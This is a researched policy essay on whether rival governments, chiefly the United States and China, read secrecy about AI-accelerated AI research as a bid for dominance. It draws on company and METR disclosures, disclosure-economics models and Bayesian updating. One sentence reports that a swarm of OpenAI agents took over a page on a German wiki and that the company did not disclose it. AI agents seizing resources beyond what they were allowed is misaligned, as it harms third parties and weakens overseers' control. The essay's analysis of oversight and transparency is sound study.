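# Is secrecy about AI research acceleration read as hostile intent?

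## What is being hidden, and what a rival could conclude from it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) use their own AI systems to write code, run experiments and analyze results for the next generation of systems. Any resulting speedup in AI research is called research acceleration. A company or a state can keep such a speedup largely to itself, possibly for ordinary reasons such as guarding a trade secret or keeping a dangerous tool away from thieves. A foreign government that notices the silence does not know the reasons and may suspect a bid for dominance, meaning an attempt to gain lasting control over rivals. Whether governments do draw that conclusion matters most for the United States and China, which lead the field and both have nuclear weapons.

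### A year of research in six months

Suppose a laboratory needs a year to find the improvements that separate one model from the next. It then hands most of the programming and testing to its AI systems, and the same work takes six months. An equally skilled competitor without such systems still needs a year. After twelve months, the laboratory has done two years' worth of research and is one year ahead.

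If the speedup stays at a factor of two, the lead grows by a year every year. But the speedup may increase, because the improved systems are also better researchers. If the first year's worth of work takes six months, the next might take three months and the one after that six weeks, which would fit three years of research into ten and a half months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop, in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce and that workforce builds better systems. The paper expresses the balance between growing research labor and diminishing returns as a number, r. Once AI does all of the research, progress fades if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r equals 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. The estimates it cites for three subfields of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9, based on limited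 data. The halving in the example is only an illustration, since there could be a shortage of computing power for experiments, tasks that resist automation, or training runs that last three months or more, any of which could stop the loop early.

From outside, the laboratory would look much as it did before. A rival government could see its buildings, power supply, chip orders and the models it sells. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five essays on the race toward AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In one of them, Miles Brundage writes that companies and countries can already make informed estimates of how much computing power others possess. It is much harder to verify how that computing power is being used, and a count of the hardware leaves out the algorithmic insights that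 let a developer get more from it. A faster way of doing research in software would not add buildings that satellites could photograph. The laboratory could even go on releasing one model a year while its own staff worked with a far better one.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. They expect companies to use a growing number of their most advanced systems this way, possibly for a system's whole service life. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 interviewees clearly addressed whether laboratories would release models capable of AI research. Half expected laboratories to keep these models internal, and only a fifth expected public release. Some also named pressures against secrecy, including the need to earn money,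 leaks by insiders and the industry's habit of boasting.

Research acceleration differs from a hidden weapon in several ways. It happens indoors, on general-purpose machines, and produces no objects, like missiles, that an inspector could count. It may also compound, so an estimate of a rival's research speed can go out of date within months, whereas a government that discovers ten hidden missiles in January can assume that there are still about ten in February. The same research serves both civilian and military purposes. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast AI with nuclear technology, which occupies dedicated facilities that inspectors can enter without learning much about the rest of a country's armed forces. Civilian and military AI look nearly identical from outside, and a closer look would expose commercial and military secrets. Information that reassures a rival can also help it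 attack or catch up, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. Vaynman and Volpe expect major advances to remain fairly visible, because companies lead the field and want publicity, but they add that visible commercial work could hide military work and so create suspicion.

### Non-disclosure, concealment and restricted release

"Secrecy" covers several practices, and each leaves a rival with different things to guess. One is non-disclosure, which means staying silent about a matter rather than denying it. The laboratory in the example does this if it publishes its models' test scores but never mentions how long the research took.

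Concealment means actively trying to stop others from finding something out. It includes lying, as when the laboratory falsely tells a journalist that its AI tools make little difference. It also includes measures that involve no lie, such as binding staff to silence or buying chips through an intermediary. Brundage notes that some actors already obscure who controls computing power, for example when one country operates a data center in another.

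Restricted release means announcing a model and its abilities while limiting who may use it. A rival without access knows roughly what the model can do, but has to guess why the developer denied it access and how the permitted users are using the model.

Under non-disclosure, the rival has to guess at the ability as well. Concealment gives the rival further evidence once it fails, because a spy or defector then reveals both the hidden fact and the effort to hide it. Concealment that works perfectly arouses no suspicion, since the rival does not know there is anything to suspect. The rival becomes suspicious only when secrecy is partial, as when it can see a large data center but is told nothing about what goes on inside.

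A single developer may at once announce a model to selected customers, say nothing about how much of the research AI systems did, and hide its training methods. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, do not yet see in AI the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Lessons from fully concealed weapons programs may therefore overstate the effects of AI secrecy today.

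### Capability, intention and action

Students of international relations separate capability, what a state is able to do, from intention, what it means to do. A rival that meets with secrecy may draw conclusions about either, and then has to decide on a response. That makes three inferences:

- about the lead: how far ahead is the other side?
- about aims: what does it want to do with its lead?
- about action: does the situation call for a response, and if so, which?

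Suppose a foreign intelligence service notices that the laboratory has stopped publishing its methods and correctly concludes that AI systems have sped up its research a great deal. The service might then wrongly conclude that the laboratory's government is making a bid for dominance, when in fact the managers went quiet to stop a domestic competitor from copying their methods and the government hardly knows about the speedup. This mistake is easy to make when the secretive party is a company. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals, warns that adversaries could believe that the American government and AI companies are closely linked even where the links are weak.

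A rival may also be right that the other government wants dominance but still blunder by attacking its laboratory, because copies of the software could survive elsewhere or the attack could start the war it was supposed to prevent. Karl Mueller, in his essay on averting attacks, adds that China's leaders might be content to let the United States go first, expecting to put the technology to better use afterwards. In that case, attacking American laboratories would be counterproductive, and spying on them would be a priority.

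A rival may also be wrong to infer fast progress from secrecy, since a laboratory may hide its research speed because the speed is disappointing. A cautious state may respond to capability alone, without considering its rival's aims, because intentions can change with the next election or leader while the lead remains. It would then act with hostility without having read the secrecy as hostile. So an arms buildup that follows a period of secrecy does not by itself show that anyone inferred a bid for dominance.

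Most responses to a feared lead, such as faster research, more espionage and tighter export rules, would fall well short of violence. The gravest is preventive attack, the use of force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Preemption, by contrast, means striking first at an enemy who is about to strike. Mueller lists missile strikes on data centers, cyberattacks, quiet sabotage and the assassination of researchers as possible means of preventive attack. He argues that leaders would attack only if they had a motive and judged that attacking was a good idea given the risks.

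Relations can deteriorate even if no state wants dominance. In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Suppose a laboratory adopts secrecy to prevent theft. A rival state cannot see whether the secrecy protects a product or a weapon, so it speeds up its own program and makes it secret too, which gives the first government a secretive competitor to worry about. Sarah Kreps, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 account of the dilemma, argues that AI sharpens it because states cannot easily observe or verify one another's capabilities. She writes that states that cannot distinguish defensive from offensive measures "assume the worst". The dilemma does not require them to go that far, since a state may respond out of caution if it thinks a bid for dominance is possible but by no means certain. Kreps supports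 her claim with the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, but those disputes also had causes other than uncertainty, so they illustrate the argument more than they test it.

### Whether a lead in AI could be decisive

A hidden lead is more alarming the more it could achieve. The greatest fear is of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to secure one's aims against all rivals and to keep doing so. Between nuclear powers, this is hard to achieve because, as Patell and Guest point out, the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptably disastrous level.

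*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two kinds of advantage that AI could give a state. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stays intact, and a "strategic monopoly" would overturn deterrence as well. The paper suggests that AI might reveal the positions of submarines and mobile missile launchers, which a country relies on to retaliate. Writers also disagree about how large a lead a state would need. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of only months could be decisive during a very rapid speedup, because AI could go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman in that time.

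James Fearon makes the most detailed case for the opposite view. He writes that to escape retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroys all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense. The strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions, and the defender can add decoys, disconnect its control systems from outside networks or hide warheads in new places. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a smuggled bomb. Fearon also argues that even enormous economic growth driven by AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another. He points to North Korea, whose nuclear weapons make it very secure against invasion despite its tiny economy.

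Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) raise a different doubt in *Against racing to AGI*. Very advanced AI might well give a decisive advantage over a rival with today's systems, but not over one whose systems are only slightly behind. Research acceleration matters here because compounding could turn a small gap into a large one.

Much of the disagreement is about whether we can infer anything from present engineering limits about machines far more intelligent than people. Rendall and colleagues compare reasoning from those limits to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them, and reply to Fearon that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Fearon answers that sensible discussion of policy is impossible if one may assume any capability that physics allows. His case is strong on invasion and nuclear retaliation but weaker on lesser advantages, since he grants that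 a one-sided ability to break into an enemy's military networks could greatly strengthen conventional operations, at least for a while. A rival could find that prospect frightening without believing in a strategic monopoly.

Even a mistaken fear can matter. Mueller holds that stability depends more on what leaders believe AI can do than on what it can do, and Rendall and colleagues expect even unjustified worries about a first strike to make states quicker to shoot in a crisis. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) cites the argument that a state falling behind would feel justified in attacking if no treaty protected its independence. But Rendall and colleagues also think that policymakers may dismiss superhuman AI as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over research that seems harmless. They consider an attack most likely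 if the other side's systems were clearly improving themselves very fast. If so, secrecy could postpone an attack as well as provoke one.

### What direct evidence would look like

To learn whether rivals read secrecy as a bid for dominance, a researcher would ideally compare two cases in which the same research program ran once in secret and once openly. The program would have the same computing power and the same lead in both cases, and would face the same rival at a similar moment in their relations. The researcher would also want a record of the rival's private assessment in each case, with separate judgments about the program's lead, its aims and the need to act.

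Each condition rules out a particular error. States tend to hide the programs that others would find most threatening, so a rival alarmed by a hidden program may be reacting mostly to the program rather than the secrecy. The assessment has to be private because governments also accuse each other in public to win budgets, allies or bargaining power. No such pair of cases exists, and no known study tests the question directly.

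The available evidence falls short of this ideal in different ways. Developers' own statements help to establish what they withhold and why, but not how a foreign government interprets it. Formal models show what a rival should conclude under stated assumptions about what each side knows and wants, but cannot establish that real governments meet those assumptions. In an experiment, researchers can vary secrecy while holding everything else fixed, though their subjects are seldom people responsible for a country's survival. Historical cases involve real leaders and sometimes opened archives, but they concern a different technology, and the effects of secrecy are hard to separate from those of ideology, espionage and older quarrels. The reactions of the United States and China to each other's AI work involve the right technology and rivals, but outsiders see mostly public statements, while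 the private assessments remain classified.

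## What AI developers disclose about research speedups, and why they withhold the rest

In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argued in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this requires evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each published such evidence in September. Outsiders can learn a good deal from it about how the companies' researchers work, but much less about how fast the research is going or what makes it faster.

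### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's main measure is an R&D Automation Index, which it introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index rates research and engineering tasks by how independently AI carries them out. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, an organization that tracks trends in the field. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the scale runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads" by completing most of the task while a person gives a high-level instruction and supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

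Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude was in effect grading its own work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk in this and the lack of a standard method.

The 26% also doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the research would run about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The actual speedup could be smaller, because AI needs time for the tasks it leads, or larger, because it also helps with many tasks it doesn't lead. Much depends on which tasks hold up the others. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had made one component of its Gemini models run 23% faster, which shortened the models' training by only 1%.

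OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is mostly about how much researchers use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, their total running time had been less than the time staff worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown.

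OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI gives no figure for the overall pace of its research. It expects the pace to rise less than the usage figures, since the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become bottlenecks.

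### How fast the research is going

In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model in September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace. Anthropic also estimated in the card a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to the commentator thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Both statements can be true, but a reader who knew only the first might think that little had changed.

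Anthropic also let an outside group, the California nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), examine its internal data. METR spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying the data and interviewing staff, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If that means 80% of the increase, Anthropic would still have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as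 before without using AI.

The estimate rests largely on an index of benchmark scores. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

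Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company as much. A foreign intelligence service that obtained only the poll results could badly overestimate the lead.

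Anyone who looked only at released models could underestimate the acceleration. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speedup of 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. thezvi writes that, from the public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate of progress.

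Anthropic's earlier public reports were less informative than they appeared. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the evidence in the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. According to the review, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and had overlooked the possibility that research might speed up a great deal before AI could do all of it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR saw both the public and the private version of the August risk report and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic may have understated it out of caution, because its figures were soon out of date, or to play the matter down. A suspicious government would probably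 assume the last.

### What stays unpublished

Anthropic has not revealed which methods produced the speedup. It had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say so, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This falls somewhere between non-disclosure and concealment, because Anthropic stopped METR from passing on what it knew, but readers can see that something is missing and roughly what it concerns.

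Anthropic also has models that outsiders cannot use. METR described three that finished training between July and October 2026, using code names different from Anthropic's internal ones. Anthropic's best models are internal for now, which is what half of the researchers in the interview study expected for models capable of AI research. But companies usually test a model for some time before releasing it, so a gap of a few months does not prove that they intend to keep it internal.

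Information about computing power for research is just as patchy. Anthropic has said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work, but not how much it used in total. OpenAI restricted work on its GPT-6 Astra model in August for security reasons. It has said that in the following week, the computing power for Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2%, while that for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. From these percentages, an analyst can infer that the other models started with almost three times as much computing power as the Astra class, which therefore had about a quarter of the total, but cannot calculate the total itself.

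Other developers have disclosed less. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has said that AI generates half of the new code at Google. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improving themselves, slowly, but he gave no figures. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese laboratories have no known index like Anthropic's. Several Chinese laboratories let anyone download their models, which is much more open than American practice, but users cannot tell from a downloaded model how long the research took or how much of it AI did. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published the cost of training its V3 model in December 2024, it left out the cost of earlier research and experiments, where research acceleration would appear.

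*When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes automated AI research as a possible source of "major strategic surprise". It also finds that the evidence about such automation depends on what companies choose to release. Anthropic has called on its competitors to publish comparable measurements, which would make it easier to tell an unusually secretive company from an ordinary one.

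### Why companies withhold it

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports two reasons that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, gave for the redactions. He said that the causes of the speedup are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the dangers that METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

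Anthropic allowed METR to publish how fast the research was going but removed much of the explanation. This fits both reasons equally well, so we cannot tell which mattered more. A company with no interest in safety would have made much the same redactions. Even in the United States, many people doubt Anthropic's motives. TechCentral.ie reports that some officials in the White House and others in the industry regard its warnings as a strategy to slow down competitors under the pretext of safety. There is little reason to expect officials in Beijing to be more trusting.

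Developers also worry about theft. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the research. This is a good reason to guard the weights and say little about how they are protected, but a weaker reason to withhold research speedups, because a speedup figure such as 1.9 is of little use to a thief. Anthropic even let METR reveal that three new models existed and when their training had ended, from which a spy could learn that there was something worth stealing.

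Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. It requires asking the stronger model a very large number of questions, but not breaking into the company's systems. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with its models, and Anthropic also treats distillation attacks as a threat. US agencies issued an advisory about distillation on 8 September 2026, and China replied to it. Since nobody can distill a model they cannot question, the threat gives companies an ordinary commercial reason to keep their best models internal or to choose their customers carefully. From China, the same precaution may look like an attempt to hold the country back. But distillation does not explain why a company would hide its research speed, because a speed figure contains no model outputs to copy.

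News of fast progress may attract investors to a company preparing to sell shares to the public, but careless claims can lead to lawsuits. Anthropic has mostly chosen to talk about its research speedup while preparing to go public. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that Anthropic suggested a slowdown of AI development days after filing confidentially for the listing, and that critics have long accused it of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. METR's assessment also came out in the month Anthropic planned to list. The listing may have influenced how the company presented the speedup.

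When developers are concerned that a model has a dangerous ability, they have tended to announce the model and limit its use. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos only to a small number of vetted organizations because of what it could do in cyberattacks. In August, after preliminary evidence that Astra had similar abilities, OpenAI placed restrictions on it that applied to the company's own researchers. A rule that hinders a company's own work is better evidence of a safety motive than a redaction that only inconveniences competitors. However, the Astra restrictions hindered OpenAI's work only modestly, because most of the computing power went to other models.

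Some information is withheld for no reason except perhaps to protect a company's reputation. In September, Fortune reported evidence that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it. That same week, OpenAI was promising more openness about its research.

A government could also order a company to keep quiet. Neither OpenAI's post nor McCandlish's explanation mentions such an order, although an order might forbid the company to mention it. The American government's public statements suggest that it isn't interested in controlling disclosure. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules.

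Chinese developers have the same commercial reasons for secrecy, and also have reason to hide computing power obtained despite American export controls. The state may give them another reason, as press reports in July 2026 described a plan to protect China's own models under national security law. If the plan goes ahead, American analysts will find it harder to learn anything from a Chinese laboratory's silence, because even a company with nothing alarming to hide may be required to stay silent.

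### What the law makes public

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries through records requests. Developers may cut trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish, but must explain what kind of information they cut and why. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but does not require companies to report how fast their research is going. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks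 and incident reports.

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers must document the computing power and time they spent training a general-purpose model and show this on request to regulators, who must keep trade secrets confidential. These duties begin when a developer puts a model on the European market, and the act's preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service. It is debatable whether this exclusion covers a model that helps to build the next commercial one. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also exclude research and development that does not provide services to the public.

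Confidential reports could let officials in California or the European Union learn about a dangerous speedup, but they can't reassure a foreign government that never sees them. OpenAI wants the law to go further and require companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. If the United States passed such a law, the Chinese government would learn more about American laboratories while the US government learned nothing new about Chinese ones, which gives US officials a reason to oppose it.

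### How much silence is normal

Anthropic and OpenAI have, as far as is known, published more about research acceleration than any other developer, but even they withhold their methods and the scale of their research computing. Such secrecy is therefore weak evidence of a bid for dominance. Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 10% chance that a laboratory is part of such a bid. If all laboratories that are part of one would hide their methods, and so would 95% of those that want only profit or safety, then learning that this laboratory hides its methods should raise the government's estimate to only about 10.5%.

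It is harder to say whether disclosing the size of the speedup is normal. Anthropic has published estimates and continued to compete, which makes commercial necessity a less convincing reason for other companies to withhold theirs. But its estimates are only months old, and it has built its reputation on talking about risk. Most developers have never published such a figure, so a laboratory that doesn't disclose its speedup is still behaving like most of its competitors.

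These comparisons also largely accept companies' accounts of their own motives, which a rival government has no reason to do. A false denial would be harder to explain innocently than silence, since a company can protect a trade secret or limit a safety risk without claiming that its research has not sped up. No such denial has come to light. The closest example is Anthropic's August report, which acknowledged some acceleration but understated how much.

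## Models of what silence reveals

If nearly every developer hides its methods, secrecy is weak evidence about any one of them. In 1981, two economists published an argument that leads to almost the opposite conclusion. They wrote about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods, and argued that someone who could speak but stays silent must have the worst possible news. This result, called unraveling, depends on conditions that AI developers only partly meet. How much their silence should alarm a rival depends on which conditions fail and by how much.

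### How unraveling works

Suppose a rival government sorts AI programs into five types by how restrained they are, from type 1, a bid for dominance, to type 5, the most restrained. The rival cannot see a program's type and considers all five equally likely. Each program's managers can prove its type without any loss or stay silent, but they cannot lie. They want the rival to think their program is as restrained as possible.

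If all five programs stay silent, the rival can only assume the average, which is 3. That is too low for types 4 and 5, so their managers disclose. The silent programs are now types 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2, so type 3 gains by disclosing as well. That leaves types 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so type 2 discloses too. Any program that is still silent must be type 1.

These rounds don't have to take place, because a rival who can follow the reasoning assumes from the start that a silent manager is type 1, and managers who expect this disclose at once. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, built a laboratory game using the same five equally likely numbers. If all players reason correctly, the only possible outcome is that everyone with a number above 1 reveals it.

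Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller gives no number, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said that there were at least three. Likewise, a buyer who hears "at least six" should expect exactly six. The seller is a monopolist, so the argument doesn't depend on competitors exposing him.

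Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can withhold but not falsify them. The buyer treats anything withheld with "extreme skepticism," and the salesman does best to disclose everything relevant to the purchase.

Applied to AI, the argument needs four conditions:

- disclosure costs the developer nothing
- the rival can check what the developer discloses
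- the rival knows that the developer has the information
- both sides agree on which news is bad

It also depends on the rival following the reasoning to the end, which many participants in Jin and colleagues' experiments did not do. Outside the laboratory, disclosure is far from complete. Jin and colleagues note that many restaurants did not post their hygiene grades until they had to, and many universities publicized only the rankings in which they did well.

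### When disclosure is costly

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that unraveling stops partway if disclosure has a cost. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives a simple version that we can adapt to AI. Let restraint be a number between 0 (a bid for dominance) and 1 (complete restraint), with every value equally likely. Proving its restraint harms a developer by an amount c, measured on the same scale. If c is 0.2, the harm is as bad for the developer as having the rival think it 0.2 less restrained than it is.

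A developer with restraint x ends up with x − c if it discloses. If it stays silent, the rival assumes it has the average restraint of all silent developers. Disclosing is better only if the developer's restraint is above some threshold T, where the two options are equally good. The silent developers are spread evenly between 0 and T, so their average restraint is T/2. Setting T − c equal to T/2 gives T = 2c.

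With c at 0.2, developers above 0.4 disclose and the rest stay silent, so the rival infers that silent developers have an average restraint of 0.2. A developer at 0.3 is more restrained than the rival thinks, but proving it would leave the developer with 0.1 instead of 0.2. With c at 0.5 or more, nobody discloses, so the rival learns nothing from silence and keeps its original estimate of 0.5.

Silence is therefore less damning the more a party would lose by speaking. AI developers would lose a lot by revealing the methods behind a speedup and much less by revealing its size.

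The rival also has to know the cost of disclosure. Suppose the cost is 0.4, because disclosure would expose the developer to theft, but the rival believes it is 0.1. All developers below 0.8 stay silent, and their true average is 0.4. The rival thinks only developers below 0.2 would stay silent, so it estimates their average at 0.1. Its reasoning is valid, but because it underestimates the cost, it mistakes protective secrecy for something close to a bid for dominance. A government that knows little about the AI business, or distrusts what companies say about theft, could easily make this mistake.

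Smith mentions the common criticism that the model assumes everyone loses the same amount by disclosing. In AI, the developers with the most effective methods presumably have the most to lose by revealing them. If some of these developers are also very restrained, they may stay silent when the model predicts they would disclose, and a rival relying on the model will judge them too harshly.

For some distributions of types, there can also be more than one equilibrium threshold. Outsiders think fairly well of silent developers when the threshold is high and many stay silent, but badly of them when it is low and few do. Two countries could therefore have different conventions, and a developer following its own country's convention could look suspicious in the other.

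According to Smith, a firm in this model would prefer to commit to never disclosing. Disclosure raises the rival's opinion of some types of firm and lowers its opinion of others by the same amount on average, so the firm would bear the cost of disclosing for no average gain. If a company or government decides to keep all research speeds secret before it knows what they are, a rival can't infer anything about a particular speed from the silence that follows. A rival could infer something from a rule adopted just after a breakthrough, so it would want to know when the rule was adopted.

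Disclosure can also burden the audience. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the least favorable fact reported. This is much milder than assuming the worst possible. Similarly, nobody could expect a developer to publish every internal measurement, so a rival should assume that the published ones are flattering without concluding that the rest are terrible.

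### When a developer may have nothing to report

Unraveling also stops if the developer may not have the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts whose release would not harm their firm's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, so they don't assume the worst, and managers with bad news can benefit from staying silent.

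Many AI developers may be unable to measure their own research speedup. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could give only a wide range for the company's speedup. If a developer has never attempted such a study, it has no figure to hide.

Suppose that the rival fears fast research, so that a small speedup is good news. Give every developer a score between 0 and 1 for how reassuring its true speed would be, with all scores equally likely. A share p of developers cannot measure their speed, whatever it is. The others can prove it for free or stay silent. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides, derives the score y below which informed developers stay silent:

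p(µ − y) = (1 − p) ∫F(x)dx

Here µ is the average score of all developers, F(x) is the share of scores below x, and the integral runs from the lowest possible score up to y. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the equation becomes p(½ − y) = (1 − p)y²/2. If a quarter of developers cannot measure their speed, y is 1/3.

We can check this with an example of 12 developers. Three stay silent because they cannot measure their speed, and their scores average 1/2. Of the nine that can, the three with scores below 1/3 also stay silent, and their scores average 1/6. The six silent developers therefore average 1/3, which is worse than the overall average of 1/2 but far better than 0, the score complete unraveling would give them.

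Silent developers get less benefit of the doubt as measurement becomes more common. If half of all developers cannot measure their speed, silence implies a score of about 0.41, and if only a tenth cannot, it implies about 0.24. Anthropic's published estimates show that a company can produce such figures, so they could make other developers' silence look worse even if those developers change nothing. Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, models a firm up for auction and finds that firms disclose more as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has any information. Similarly, if a spy learned that a laboratory had measured its speedup, but not the result, the laboratory could no longer excuse its silence by saying it had no measurement.

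Developers can respond by staying ignorant. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work in which sellers choose not to test their products so that nobody can later demand the results. They also cite a model in which a seller keeps quiet about good news because disclosing it would make later silence about bad news harder to explain. If a laboratory published its research speed every quarter, it would have the same difficulty explaining the first quarter it chose to withhold. Even a developer that runs a study may get no clear answer. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, sellers' tests are sometimes inconclusive, and a seller who knows that his product is poor stays silent and passes for one whose tests gave no clear result.

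### How much secrecy should change a rival's estimate

A rival government rarely knows which of these reasons explains a particular silence. It can still estimate how often programs of each kind are secret and use Bayes' rule to update its estimate of a program's aim. Suppose it initially sees a 10% chance that a program is a bid for dominance and thinks 95% of such bids are secret. Of 1,000 programs, 100 would be bids for dominance, and 95 of those would be secret. The other 900 would be benign, meaning they seek only profit or safety.

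If 80% of benign programs are secret too, there are 720 of them, and 95 of the 815 secret programs are bids for dominance. Learning that a program is secret then raises the estimated chance that it is a bid for dominance from 10% to about 12%. If only 20% of benign programs are secret, there are 180 of them, and the estimate rises to about 35%. The table adds two other cases and shows how the estimate changes when a program turns out to be open.

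| Share of benign programs that are secret | Estimate if the program is secret | Estimate if the program is open |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 12% | 3% |
| 50% | 17% | 1% |
| 20% | 35% | under 1% |

A rival can thus find the same secrecy almost meaningless or quite alarming, depending on how secretive it expects innocent programs to be. It may base that expectation on its own country's companies. An analyst in Beijing, used to China's downloadable models, might find an American company's refusal to release its models for download more suspicious than an American analyst would. Silence about research speed should look more ordinary to the Beijing analyst, since Chinese companies are usually silent about it too.

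The case in which 80% of benign programs are secret shows that openness can be much stronger evidence than secrecy. Secrecy raises the estimate by about two percentage points, while openness lowers it by more than seven. A developer that stays silent for ordinary reasons may therefore do little to alarm its rival but miss a chance to reassure it. This assumes that few programs seeking dominance would be open. If such programs could easily pretend to be open, openness would not reassure a rival.

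An analyst can also go wrong by counting the same secrecy several times. Suppose a laboratory withholds its methods, research speed, computing power, internal models and security arrangements. If the analyst treated these as five independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as in the 80% case, the estimate would rise from 10% to about 21%. But a single company policy may explain all five, in which case the estimate should still be about 12%.

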